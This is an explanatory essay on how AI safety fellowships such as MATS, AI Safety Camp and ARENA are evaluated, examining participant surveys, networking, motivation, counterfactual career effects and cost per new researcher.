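# Networking and motivation as the reported value of AI safety fellowships

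## What the fellowships do and what they hope to change

AI safety fellowships are programs of a few weeks to a few months in which newcomers do guided research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. When organisers ask participants afterwards what they gained, many say they valued the people they met and the confidence and direction they gained as much as the research they produced. The programs' actual effects may differ from these reports, since a participant can leave grateful and motivated but still take the job they would have taken anyway.

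MATS and AI Safety Camp (AISC) both try to bring newcomers into AI safety work. MATS pays its fellows to work full time under experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley or London. AISC participants work online in small teams for ten hours a week, with little or no pay.

### MATS

Older reports call the program SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), where it began. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023), a note on the funder's grant of $245,000 towards the program, expands MATS as Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now expands it as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and participants are now called "fellows" instead of "scholars". SERI also ran a separate summer fellowship on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival from any source, so its participants' answers are at best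 indirect evidence about MATS.

MATS has grown fast. Its first full-scale round had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Four years later, MATS's *Summer 2026* listed 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest round to date. In 2026 MATS moved to three rounds a year. The autumn round lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December, and the next runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027.

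Anyone aged 18 or over may apply, with or without experience in AI safety, but fellows tend to be well educated. MATS reported that of the 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, 28 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and only 3 percent had never been to college. Almost half were students.

Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, policy or biosecurity. Those who pass this stage then apply to streams, each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors, and may be given interviews, coding tests or sample tasks. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and the matching produces a single offer.

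Once there, a fellow works 40 hours a week on a research project. How the project starts varies by stream. MATS's *Autumn 2026* explains that in the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at an opening session and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, work in its offices and typically spend a quarter of their time working with or learning from researchers other than their mentor. Across the program, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks progress and helps when a project gets stuck. Fellows usually hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

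Many fellows continue past the twelve weeks. A fellow with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can apply for a paid extension of six to twelve months, and in recent rounds about 80 percent of applicants received one. This matters when judging the program by what its alumni do later, because a "twelve-week fellowship" on a CV may have been more than a year of supported work.

MATS will pay fellows $1,600 a week this coming winter, or $19,200 for the full program, and cover travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. It also provides a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others. These terms change from round to round. The stipend for the twelve weeks of summer 2026 was $15,000, or $1,250 a week, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for applicants, still lists that lower figure for the winter round.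 Fellows pay nothing to take part, and MATS, a non-profit, relies on funders.

It is unclear how much the money matters to participants. Before the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that MATS then settled on, and 35 percent said they would have come for free. MATS cautioned that alumni were answering with hindsight and that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Still, alumni who said they would have worked three months unpaid presumably thought they were gaining something besides money.

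### AI Safety Camp

AISC starts from projects instead of mentors. Someone with an idea and some research experience applies to lead a team, and the organisers help turn the idea into a workable plan. Newcomers then apply to join. For the 2026 round, AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* listed 27 projects on 1 November 2025 and took applications for three weeks, after which the leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. After an opening weekend in January, teams met weekly until 19 April, with each member expected to put in ten hours a week. The organisers planned online presentations for the end of April. Some teams carry on afterwards. Larkin's calendar lists 29 November 2026 as the closing date for applications to join a team in the next round.

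A team usually has three to five people, including the lead. In 2024, AI Safety Camp counted 130 participants across 26 projects. The projects vary far more than those at MATS, and some are barely research. AI Safety Camp's published list for 2026 includes a study of when probes (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour) stop working, a simulation of a market in permits for large training runs, and a YouTube channel about losing control of AI.

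Guidance also differs at AI Safety Camp (AISC), which asks research project leads for experience such as one year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation, or an earlier round of AISC or MATS. A newcomer may therefore be learning from someone only slightly more experienced. In such a program, teammates probably matter more and expert instruction less.

Donors cover the organisers' salaries, and participants mostly volunteer their evenings. When AI Safety Camp called for project leads for 2026, it had no money for stipends and said that any it found would go only to people living in low-income countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, then offered to match donations up to $110,000, and AI Safety Camp set aside part of that for these stipends. For the next round, AI Safety Camp estimated basic running costs at up to $126,000, again with matched donations.

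In a fundraiser for its 2026 round, AI Safety Camp calculated that $40,000 in donations and $21,000 left over from earlier camps would pay two organisers to run 25 projects. MATS will spend about the same amount this winter on stipends for three fellows. However, a MATS fellow puts in 480 hours, compared with about 140 for an AI Safety Camp participant. Because the amounts of training are so different, a funder comparing the two programmes can't assume that a survey score means the same thing for both.

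### How a fellowship might help

Organisers hope fellowships will do several things at once. GovAI, a research centre that runs fellowships in AI policy, lists most of them in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026): fellows deepen their understanding, meet experts, and build skills and a professional profile while doing a research project. These aims are worth considering separately because a program could do well on one and badly on another.

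The most obvious way a fellowship can do good is through the research done during the program. Suppose a team shows that a common method of monitoring a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, and engineers elsewhere stop relying on it. That work has done some good even if everyone on the team goes back to their old job. AI Safety Camp says its 2025 projects led to results including published papers and grants for follow-up research.

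Skills learned from a mentor last longer than any one project. For example, a fellow brings in a chart that seems to confirm her hypothesis, and her mentor asks what it would have looked like if the hypothesis were false. She then asks herself the same question before she runs any later experiment. MATS calls part of this skill "taste", meaning good judgement about which questions to pursue and when to drop one.

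Fellowships also introduce participants to people who can help them. Peers, meaning the other participants in the same round, can help immediately, for example with debugging code. An outside researcher met at a talk may help months later, when her team is hiring. Organisers often count "connections", people whom a participant would feel able to ask for advice, help or collaboration, but they differ on whether to include peers. MATS says it urges people to attend in person so that they have daily contact with the rest of the cohort and the wider field.

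Confidence and motivation are harder to see from outside. Suppose a software engineer has read about AI risk in the evenings for two years and assumed that the research was for people with doctorates. She finishes a small project, a stranger asks to use her code, and a week later she sends off her first job application. A real case shows how hard it is to judge a program's effect on motivation. Erik Leklem, who was leaving a US government career in national security, wrote on AISC's fundraising page that the camp had been "a big part of further activating me" towards full-time work in AI safety. The word "further" suggests that he was already moving towards that work, and he wrote the comment in the middle of the program, alongside a donation to it.

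A fellowship can also help someone choose a career. A physics student might spend three months studying the inner workings of language models, find the work tedious, and look forward only to the policy reading group, so she applies for policy jobs. Someone else might learn that AI safety is a poor fit for them. AI Safety Camp presents its flexible remote hours as a way to find this out while keeping a degree or a day job. That person benefits from the fellowship, even though they would look like a failure in a count of alumni who work in AI safety.

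The last route is the credential, a sign such as a program's name on a CV that employers or funders take as evidence of ability. For example, a hiring manager with many applications and little time gives those that mention MATS a second look. Fellowships also treat other fellowships as credentials. One researcher's biography in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, mentions two completed fellowships, MATS and LASR, and AISC accepts a finished fellowship as proof of research experience for its project leads. A credential can advance a career even if its holder learned nothing, because the employer may trust the program's admissions more than its teaching.

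People in the field use the term career capital for the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that help someone get later work, but not for motivation. A person can have plenty of career capital and no wish to work on AI safety, or badly want to help and have no career capital yet, and a program might change one without changing the other.

In practice, these routes overlap. Nina Panickssery joined MATS in the summer of 2023 under the researcher Evan Hubinger and published a paper on steering the language model Llama 2. The paper won an award at a leading conference. She then became a research scientist at Anthropic and has since mentored MATS fellows. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, she praises the program as a quick way to build skills and meet collaborators. It is unclear, possibly even to her, whether the paper, the skills, the contacts or having MATS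 on her CV did most to get her the job.

### Why organisers ask the participants

Research is hard to grade, which gives organisers more reason to consider how people felt. MATS has tried grading it. In the winter of 2023–24, alumni gave the scholars' research plans a median mark of 76 out of 100, and crowdsourced marks for the final talks had a median of 86. Marks like these can identify a muddled plan or a good talk, but they cannot settle whether a line of research will matter, and experts disagree fundamentally about that. Views in AISC's own project list range from the belief that aligning an AI with somebody's wishes is not too hard to the belief that keeping a fully autonomous AI safe is impossible. A reviewer who holds the second view has little reason to admire a neat paper that assumes the first.

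Citations to fellows' papers take time to accumulate. MATS counted over 7,400 when it advertised the summer 2026 round and more than 17,000 by the time applications for winter 2027 closed. Career outcomes take even longer to appear. A fellow may take a year's extension and then go back to finish a degree before looking for a job, and by then the organisers have had to plan and run several more rounds.

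A questionnaire in the final week is easy to run because everyone is still around to fill it in. Organisers usually use the answers to write a retrospective, a report on how one round of the program went. Some of the answers help them run the program. After alumni named the stipends they would have accepted, MATS cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30 and could take about 18 more scholars on the same budget. But organisers also have to raise money, and reporting good outcomes helps them do it. AISC's appeal for donations includes a long list of positions its alumni went on to hold. The list may well be accurate, but readers have reason to ask what was left off it.

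The hardest thing to establish is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the program. Take a graduate who finishes a fellowship in August and joins a safety team in October. The fellowship changed her career if she would otherwise have gone to work for a bank, but not if the team had already offered her the job in May. MATS states that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, a figure that includes both kinds of people.

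Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AISC project, guessed in January 2025 that without the camp their full-time work in the field would have started "at least 1 year later". On that account the camp brought Gil's career forward, which is worth much less than creating a career, although Gil also thought that some European technical standards would have been much weaker without the lab.

At the start of the 2023–24 winter round, MATS asked its scholars what they would be doing without the program. Twenty-four percent expected to be doing alignment research on their own, 13 percent expected to be doing it with a mentor, and 21 percent expected to be at a technology company working on something other than alignment. One scholar named another fellowship and, failing that, a PhD. The scholars had just passed up these alternatives, so they probably knew them well. But MATS asked only about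 that winter, and someone who would have spent it writing ordinary software might have applied again in the spring.

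## Reading what participants say they valued

MATS participants value mentors and peers about equally, and which ranks higher depends on how MATS asks. In its 2023 and 2024 surveys, mentors ranked higher when scholars had to divide the credit and when only the highest ratings counted. Peers ranked higher when alumni could praise several parts of the program.

### Mentors and peers

In the summer of 2023, MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. In their retrospective on that round, Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 61 percent of scholars attributed at least half the value of the program to their mentor. Because the question asks for a share, the more a scholar valued the rest of the program, the smaller her mentor's share would be. A scholar who learned a great deal from her mentor, and even more from the people working near her, might answer 40 percent and so appear to care less about mentoring.

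Scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and many who gave their mentor a small share of the credit still reviewed that mentor warmly. Two reviews with almost identical praise, possibly from teammates, accompanied credit shares of 65 and 40 percent. Rocket and colleagues attribute the low shares to the weight some scholars put on their cohort and on the wider research community in Berkeley.

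Rocket and colleagues also found that, among scholars who rated their mentors equally highly, those who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation tended to give the mentor a larger share of the credit. They take this to mean that people with ties to the field gained less from peers and the Berkeley community. That is plausible, since someone who has already interned at a safety organisation needs introductions less. If it's right, a program that recruits outsiders should expect peers to matter more. But the pattern comes from at most 60 people, and there are other explanations. For example, an experienced scholar may get more out of an hour with an expert because she brings better questions.

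For the winter of 2023–24, MATS changed the question and asked scholars to grade the parts of the program, from "little or no value" up to "most valuable part of MATS". MATS reports that 38 percent gave mentorship the top grade and that half of the remaining scholars gave it to their peers, which works out to 31 percent of respondents. Of the 61 scholars who answered, about 23 gave the top grade to mentorship and 19 to peers.

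The 31 percent figure assumes that the remaining scholars included the 15 of 61 who gave no part of the program the top grade. If MATS left those 15 out before taking half, only about 12 people, or 19 percent, gave peers the top grade. The 31 percent figure is more likely, since half of 38 people is exactly 19, while half of 23 is not a whole number. But it may be too low if the form let scholars give two parts the top grade, because the count for peers would then leave out anyone who chose both mentorship and peers.

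In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people answered, or 46 percent of those alumni. Of the respondents, 82 percent called their peers either the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship, a difference of about seven people. Because these figures combine the top two grades, someone who rated mentorship the most valuable part and peers a significant portion counts equally toward both. Peers could therefore have the higher total even if more alumni rated mentorship the most valuable part, so these results need not conflict with the winter scholars' answers.

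A bad match may also lower the figure for mentors more than the figure for peers, because a scholar who dislikes one peer can spend time with the others but may have nobody to replace a distant mentor. According to MATS, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

More than half the alumni did not answer, and those who had stayed in touch with people from the program were probably easier to reach, which would bias the results toward peers in particular. When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 123 replied, and MATS warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". The 2024 sample is probably skewed in the same way.

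Some participants could not separate mentors from peers. One winter scholar, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from a fellow scholar and a research manager. An alum who most valued gaining a better picture of the field described this as "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people". Given these answers, a gap of four or seven people is too small to support a choice between paying for better mentors and paying for a larger cohort.

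### Who counts as a connection

"Networking" can mean getting to know the other participants or meeting researchers outside the program, and many survey answers mix the two. At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked scholars how many AI safety professionals they knew and felt comfortable asking for advice or support, and suggested counting those they could contact for 30 minutes of career advice. It also asked how many people they could approach about collaborating on a research project. The median scholar's answer to each question rose by five.

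Yet the median scholar in the same round rated "other connections", which included people met outside MATS, as only a small portion of the program's value. The two results are consistent if many of the five new professional connections were fellow scholars, whom MATS says it counted.

MATS believes its networking events also contributed, because scholars who took part remotely reported smaller increases. But remote scholars also missed the shared office and meals with peers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the events themselves contributed. The evidence is weaker still because only five of the 63 scholars were remote for the whole program.

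Scholars cared whether events let them meet people outside MATS. Some were unhappy with a lunch at FAR Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley, and MATS blames the high ratio of its scholars to people who worked there. Scholars rated a dinner at Constellation, another office, about a point higher than the previous summer's dinner at MATS's own office. They gave their highest rating to a large outside conference.

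ERA's account of its 2023 fellowship distinguishes peers from outside contacts more clearly. The 24 researchers spent eight weeks on existential risks, including nuclear war, climate change and AI. ERA reports that many fellows rated their interactions with other fellows as the most important part, but does not say how many.

ERA uses "networking" to mean only deliberate conversations with experts and practitioners, and by that definition the fellowship fell short. The organisers had planned to shift towards networking as the weeks went on, but fellows wanted more time for their research, and the August holidays made events hard to arrange. The organisers ran 34 speaker events, some of which led to useful calls, but they thought mentors, research managers and other fellows had done more to connect people. The fellows had praised each other's company, so a funder who read only that they valued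 their connections might mistakenly pay for more receptions with outside experts.

### What the counts miss

These numbers measure how many people a participant feels able to ask, which depends partly on the participant's confidence. In the summer of 2023, one scholar went from 0 available contacts to 999, explaining that it now felt possible to message or call "anyone quite literally". This increase presumably reflects a large gain in confidence more than the number of people the scholar met in eight weeks. Rocket and colleagues left this scholar out of their charts, but smaller increases may also partly reflect greater confidence.

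The estimates are also rough. Another scholar reported 30 contacts at the start and 20 at the end, probably because scholars could not see their earlier answers. The median increase in professional contacts that summer was 4.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so gains varied widely among scholars.

A count of connections also doesn't show whether anyone uses them. The alumni survey comes closer to measuring this, because people were looking back after months or years. Sixty-three percent said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 54 percent a mentor or adviser, while 15 percent had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS listed. One alum described two years of continuous research discussion with a mentor. Another said that researchers met during the program had since asked for comments on drafts. But in the percentages, a collaborator on three papers counts the same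 as a collaborator on one abandoned project.

Forty-six percent of alumni said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, and MATS concluded that it could do more to provide them. Scholars from the summer of 2023 had typically left with five or six more potential collaborators than they arrived with. Knowing potential collaborators evidently does not guarantee finding the right one when a project starts.

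The counts also don't show whether two people would have met anyway. At the time of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS estimated that the whole field had roughly 500 technical researchers. In a field that small, two people working on the same problem have a fair chance of meeting at a conference or through a shared acquaintance, so the program may have brought their meeting forward by only a few months. But a newcomer in a city with no other safety researchers may not have made the same connection without the program. One alum said that they would have made none of their connections without MATS, and that they would probably have been less committed to the field without the community they found there.

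A year after the program, organisers could ask each alum who had helped them most, what that person had done, and whether the two had known each other before the program. A funder would probably learn more from ten such answers than from a median increase of five.

### Research output

The MATS ratings are weak evidence that participants cared little about their research. MATS asked scholars to grade parts of the program, such as mentorship, the office and the seminars, but the grades it reported did not include one for the research they produced, so research could not rank first. Also, much of what mentors do is help with research, so a scholar who praises a mentor is partly praising the project.

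The alumni survey gives stronger reasons to take research output seriously. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program. The most common kind of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers share their work. Others had published conference and journal papers. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If that figure refers only to people who had published, about 53 percent of all respondents said this (0.68 × 0.78).

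"Possibly" is an easy answer to give, and MATS combines it with "probably" in its main figure. The more specific answers are more modest. Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, 14 percent said by one to six months, and 8 percent said it had made the work much better. Even so, a program that helped a third of its alumni publish work they would not otherwise have written would have had a real effect on a field of a few hundred people.

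Participants surveyed at the end of a program can say how much they valued their peers, but many of their papers are not yet finished. MATS interviewed and surveyed scholars who had stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024. Almost all stayed because they were excited to continue their research, and they generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks. About 75 percent of extension scholars went on to publish in some form, including blog posts and code.

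The figures for peer-reviewed papers are less certain because MATS gives 57 percent as a share of the scholars who published in one place and as a share of the whole cohort in another. If the first is correct, about 43 percent of extension scholars had a paper accepted. The findings also rest on two small surveys, one with 16 responses and one with 18, from a group of 36.

At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75 percent of scholars called their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, making it the most commonly named obstacle. At the end of the following winter program, the figure was still over 60 percent. A scholar can value peers more than anything else in the program and still need a paper to get an interview.

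Some programs prioritize producing a paper. At LASR Labs, a full-time program in London, teams of three or four people work with a supervisor to write an academic-style paper. LASR Labs advertises its conference acceptances, including three papers in 2025 at the main conference of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning venue. Participants may well enjoy their teammates most, but a funder can read the papers without relying on what participants say.

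### Newer answers from ARENA

The MATS and ERA feedback covers programs from 2024 and earlier, and MATS has since doubled in size. More recent answers come from ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety. After each of its last three reported rounds, ARENA asked participants, "What was the most valuable thing you gained from the programme?" The organisers sorted the written answers into themes, and one answer could count towards several.

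| Gain mentioned | Spring 2025 (23 answered) | Autumn 2025 (26 answered) | Early 2026 (29 answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and knowledge | 13 (57%) | 11 (42%) | 14 (48%) |
| Meeting people | 9 (39%) | 14 (54%) | 12 (41%) |
| Confidence | 6 (26%) | 13 (50%) | 12 (41%) |
| Final project | 1 (4%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (7%) |

Connections are still among the benefits participants mention most often. Since autumn 2025, participants have mentioned confidence nearly as often as skills, or more often. The order changes from round to round, and the differences are usually only a few people. In ARENA's early 2026 count, skills had two more mentions than connections and confidence, which tied. The previous autumn, connections came first and skills third.

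These results apply only partly to research fellowships. ARENA participants follow a set curriculum with teaching assistants, so their answers can't be used to compare the value of peers with that of research mentors. The final project lasts only one week, so its low score is weak evidence of what people would think of three months of research.

The percentages in the table are shares of the people who answered. ARENA's own percentages are harder to compare. Its spring 2025 figure for skills, 57 percent, is a share of people, while its autumn figure, 24 percent, is a share of all the gains they mentioned. As a share of people, the figure for skills fell from 57 to 42 percent.

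The themes also changed. In spring, the organisers had separate categories for the ability to carry out a project quickly and the ability to keep learning alone. Neither category was used in autumn, and some answers of that kind may have been counted under "confidence" instead, which would explain part of its rise from six mentions to 13.

Participants also interpreted the question differently. One person in the spring round named the connections and discussions as the most valuable part, reasoning that the teaching material was free online and that they could have worked through it alone, though with much more effort. This person was comparing the fellowship with what they could have done without it. Someone who had learned just as much might have thought only about what they could now do, and answered "skills".

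The ranking changes again when participants are asked what they enjoyed. In the same round, eight of the 28 participants chose the final project as their favourite part of the curriculum, tied with the week on the inner workings of language models. Only one person named the project as their most valuable gain.

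## Testing whether motivation and careers changed

Asking people the same questions before and after a program tests for change better than asking only at the end. In the summer of 2022, three fellowships did this together: SERI at Stanford, CHERI in Switzerland and CERI in Cambridge. Each paid between 21 and 33 people to research existential risks for eight or ten weeks. Networking was among the benefits the fellows valued most, but their stated chance of a career in the field did not rise.

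### Before and after in 2022

The three programs covered nuclear war, climate change and biological risks as well as AI. Of their 78 fellows, 50 filled in the final survey. To keep the answers anonymous, the organisers asked fellows to make up a private code and enter it in each survey. Many fellows skipped a survey or could not reproduce their code, so the organisers could match only 25 final surveys to a first one. The evidence on individual change therefore comes from about a third of the fellows, probably the more conscientious ones.

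At the end of the program, fellows ticked the parts they had found most valuable. The analysis gave each fellow one point and split it evenly among the boxes they ticked, so someone who ticked four boxes gave each 0.25 points. Networking, learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs scored highest. But splitting points can rank a benefit below one that fewer fellows ticked. Suppose three fellows each tick networking and three benefits other than research skills, while a fourth ticks only research skills. Networking scores 0.75 and research skills score 1, although three times as many fellows ticked networking.

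The fellows also estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average began at about 0.8 and did not measurably change. They rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of a year or more, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating did not measurably change either, though many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so.

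The career estimates may have stayed flat because someone who starts at 0.8 can't rise far, but the average could still have reached 0.9, which would have halved the fellows' doubt. CHERI's fellows started lower and had more room to rise, yet four of their estimates fell significantly, though CHERI also had the largest single increase.

A better explanation is that the programs mostly admitted people who had already decided. CERI had about 650 applications for 24 places. CHERI had only about 80 applications, and deliberately chose some people who knew less about the subject. About two-thirds of the fellows in a similar program at the University of Chicago were newcomers, and its organiser reported a dramatic rise in how important the fellows thought the work was. Many also wrote that they now intended to do this work, which they had not said at the start. But the organiser gave no figures,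 and intentions stated at the end of an enjoyable summer are weak evidence that fellows will go on to careers in the field.

Other evidence also suggests that many people commit before they reach a fellowship. In 2023 the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25 percent named a university group and 2 percent named SERI MATS. MATS was still new, so its low figure doesn't show that the program was ineffective. The sample was haphazard, and people may have favoured programs they knew the funder supported. But Catherine Brewer, who went through CERI and now works for the funder, also described being persuaded before applying. Friends in an Oxford student group convinced Brewer to take AI safety seriously,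 and someone in the group then suggested CERI.

Another possible reason the comfort ratings stayed flat is that the fellows became more skilled but also learned how hard research is. Someone who had never been stuck on a problem for three weeks might rate her comfort with research at 7 in June and, despite having learned a lot, at 7 again in August. The fellows did think their research skills had improved, rating their gain at 5.7 on average, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. Learning how hard research is would also explain the few sharp falls in comfort. However, comfort with entrepreneurial projects, which the organisers had asked about as a comparison, rose more than comfort with research. The fellows may have just become a little more confident about everything.

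Asking fellows how likely they are to pursue a career in AI safety also misses changes in what they do in that career. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023, so he would presumably have given a high probability both before and after the programme. Yet *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes him as saying that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he later founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

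In the 2022 survey, in-person and remote fellows differed most clearly in how many contacts they made. Fellows who spent at least part of the program in person left with about 10 other fellows they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with 4 for fully remote fellows. The in-person group expected to stay in touch with about five people, and the remote group with about two. These counts cover only peers, so they avoid the ambiguity in MATS's figures. CHERI's fellows were together for little more than a week and a weekend, but they made about as many contacts as fellows who spent the whole summer together. However, nearly all the remote fellows were at SERI, and fellows weren't randomly assigned to work remotely, so the gap may partly reflect who they were.

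### What participants meant by motivation

The 2022 survey treated motivation mainly as a career plan, but participants in an early round of AI Safety Camp described motivation to work hard during the program itself. The round ended with a ten-day retreat in the Czech countryside, and 21 people filled in the feedback form. One wrote that the others were "motivated which in turn motivated me". Another kept working hard with one teammate after they had effectively lost half their team. One participant called the retreat one of the most productive ten-day periods of their life, and another said they had not been so productive in months.

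Very small successes sometimes gave participants confidence. One participant's best moment was fixing the bugs in a short program and getting it to run. Another said that testing their fit for the field was one of the best parts of the camp.

Peers could also discourage people. One participant felt bad because others seemed to have achieved more, and another felt guilty that their team worked less well than the rest. A third found team discussions a chore. These experiences are not visible in the average rating for the camp as a whole, which was 4.76 out of 5.

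The same people rated the weeks of online preparation much lower than the retreat that followed (3.33 against 4.48). One team lost momentum soon after it formed because nobody knew who should lead. Others asked for regular check-ins, small compulsory deliverables or more outside pressure. The gap in ratings is a reason not to assume that the energy people described carries over to today's online camps, although reading papers alone is bound to be less fun than a retreat.

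One alumnus of the camp called its main benefit a "hero licence", meaning encouragement from others to attempt something difficult. In a comment on a later assessment of the camp, the alumnus guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort had needed this encouragement, and that it worked far better in person. If that guess is right, the average change across all participants could be close to zero even though the camp mattered a great deal to a minority.

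### How many careers AI Safety Camp changed

That assessment is the most serious public attempt to count career changes at a fellowship. AI Safety Camp's organisers paid the research firm Arb $10,000 for it. Holton and Yagudin wrote the report, and they disclose that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp with friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

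Holton and Yagudin first looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. They found 21 who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that followed from it. After removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they judged that 8 of the 101, or 7.9 percent, had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

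This method can overstate the camp's effect, since many participants were at an age when people publish their first paper anyway, and all had been interested enough in AI safety to apply. It can also understate the effect, because the second step would exclude an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp had persuaded to switch to safety, as well as anyone who went into policy or operations and never published.

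Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. With so few replies, it matters that the report elsewhere counts five pivotal cases and names Leech, Arb's own co-founder, as a typical one.

People whose lives a program changed are more likely to answer its survey, as are people with a grievance. Holton and Yagudin therefore calculated the share of participants for whom the camp was pivotal by assuming it was pivotal for no one who did not reply. The result was 4 of all 249 participants, or 1.6 percent. This is a lower bound only if those four were right that the camp was pivotal for them. It is also hard to reconcile with the other method, because the 8 people found by tracking would already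 make up 3.2 percent of the 249.

Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent. To estimate the cost per new researcher, they assumed 100 participants a year and annual spending of between $60,000 and $300,000. At 10 percent, the camp produces ten new researchers a year, so the lower budget comes to $6,000 per researcher. The last row of the table below repeats the calculation at 1.6 percent.

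| Participants who become researchers because of the camp | Cost of each at $60,000 a year | Cost of each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, paid about $53,000 for a year of training and $80,000 for a year of an AI safety researcher's work. On the lower budget, the camp looks cheap even at 1.6 percent, but on the higher budget, each new researcher would cost more than two years of an existing researcher's work. If the camp's basic running costs were $126,000, the top of its latest estimate, each new researcher would cost $12,600 to $25,200 at Arb's preferred rates and nearly $79,000 at the 1.6 percent floor.

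These figures exclude the participants' time. At about 140 hours each, 100 participants put in 14,000 hours, or 1,400 to 2,800 for every new researcher at Arb's preferred rates. That time isn't wasted, but most of it comes from people whose careers the camp does not change.

The calculation also leaves out most of what participants meant by motivation. Holton and Yagudin start from a formula in which a field's productivity is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their individual productivity and how well the field allocates them to projects. Effort includes how many hours people work, so motivation would show up there. They concentrate on the number of researchers because it can keep growing, while the hours each person can work are limited. They doubt that a short camp changes effort for long, and they leave effort out because it is so hard to measure.

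The omission could matter. Of the 101 people tracked, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. If a camp left 50 such people working 10 percent harder than they otherwise would have, the formula implies a benefit equal to five extra researchers, which is the low end of Arb's estimate for 100 participants. Nobody knows the true effect, which could be zero.

The survey gave some evidence that connections lasted. The median respondent had interacted with five other participants since the camp. Two respondents had started AI safety collaborations, unrelated to their camp projects, with people they met at the camp.

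### What a better evaluation would do

The simplest improvement is to ask participants to divide 100 points among the benefits of the program. A fellow could then give 60 points to her peers and 5 to her paper, whereas ticking boxes would count both equally. In 2023, MATS asked scholars only what share of the benefit came from their mentor. The list of benefits should also include motivation. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about what caused the program's effect on them, the most common answers were skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24), but the published list had no entry for motivation or confidence.

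Organisers should then link each person's answers over time. They could give every fellow a random code at the start and have someone outside the program keep the key, so that fellows don't have to remember their codes. The application form can serve as the first survey if it asks what applicants plan to do if rejected. Applicants may exaggerate their commitment, so asking again soon after admission would be a useful check.

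Following up with people who don't reply matters more than writing a longer questionnaire. In the Arb survey, 225 of 249 participants did not answer. The share of all participants for whom the camp was pivotal could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 percent, if it was pivotal for none of those 225, to 92 percent, if it was pivotal for all of them. An evaluator could pick 30 of them at random and keep calling until nearly all had answered. Comparing their answers with the original responses would show how unusual the original respondents were.

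Someone other than the fellow has to judge whether the fellow's skills improved. Fellows could criticise one flawed paper at the start and a similar one at the end, and graders could score both critiques without knowing which came first. Mentors' ratings are a poor substitute. MATS (2026) analysed ratings from several rounds and found that mentors' scores for different qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression of the fellow.

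The last step is to find out what happened to applicants who narrowly missed admission. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. Thomas-Walters points out that people willing to join MATS unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field without it.

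Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores that programs already give applicants. If the cutoff is 70, someone with 71 and someone with 69 are probably about equally able, and the main difference is that one got in. An evaluator could look up applicants just above and just below the cutoff 18 months later and compare how many work full time on AI safety. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Most of the outcomes are visible on public profiles, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores this way.

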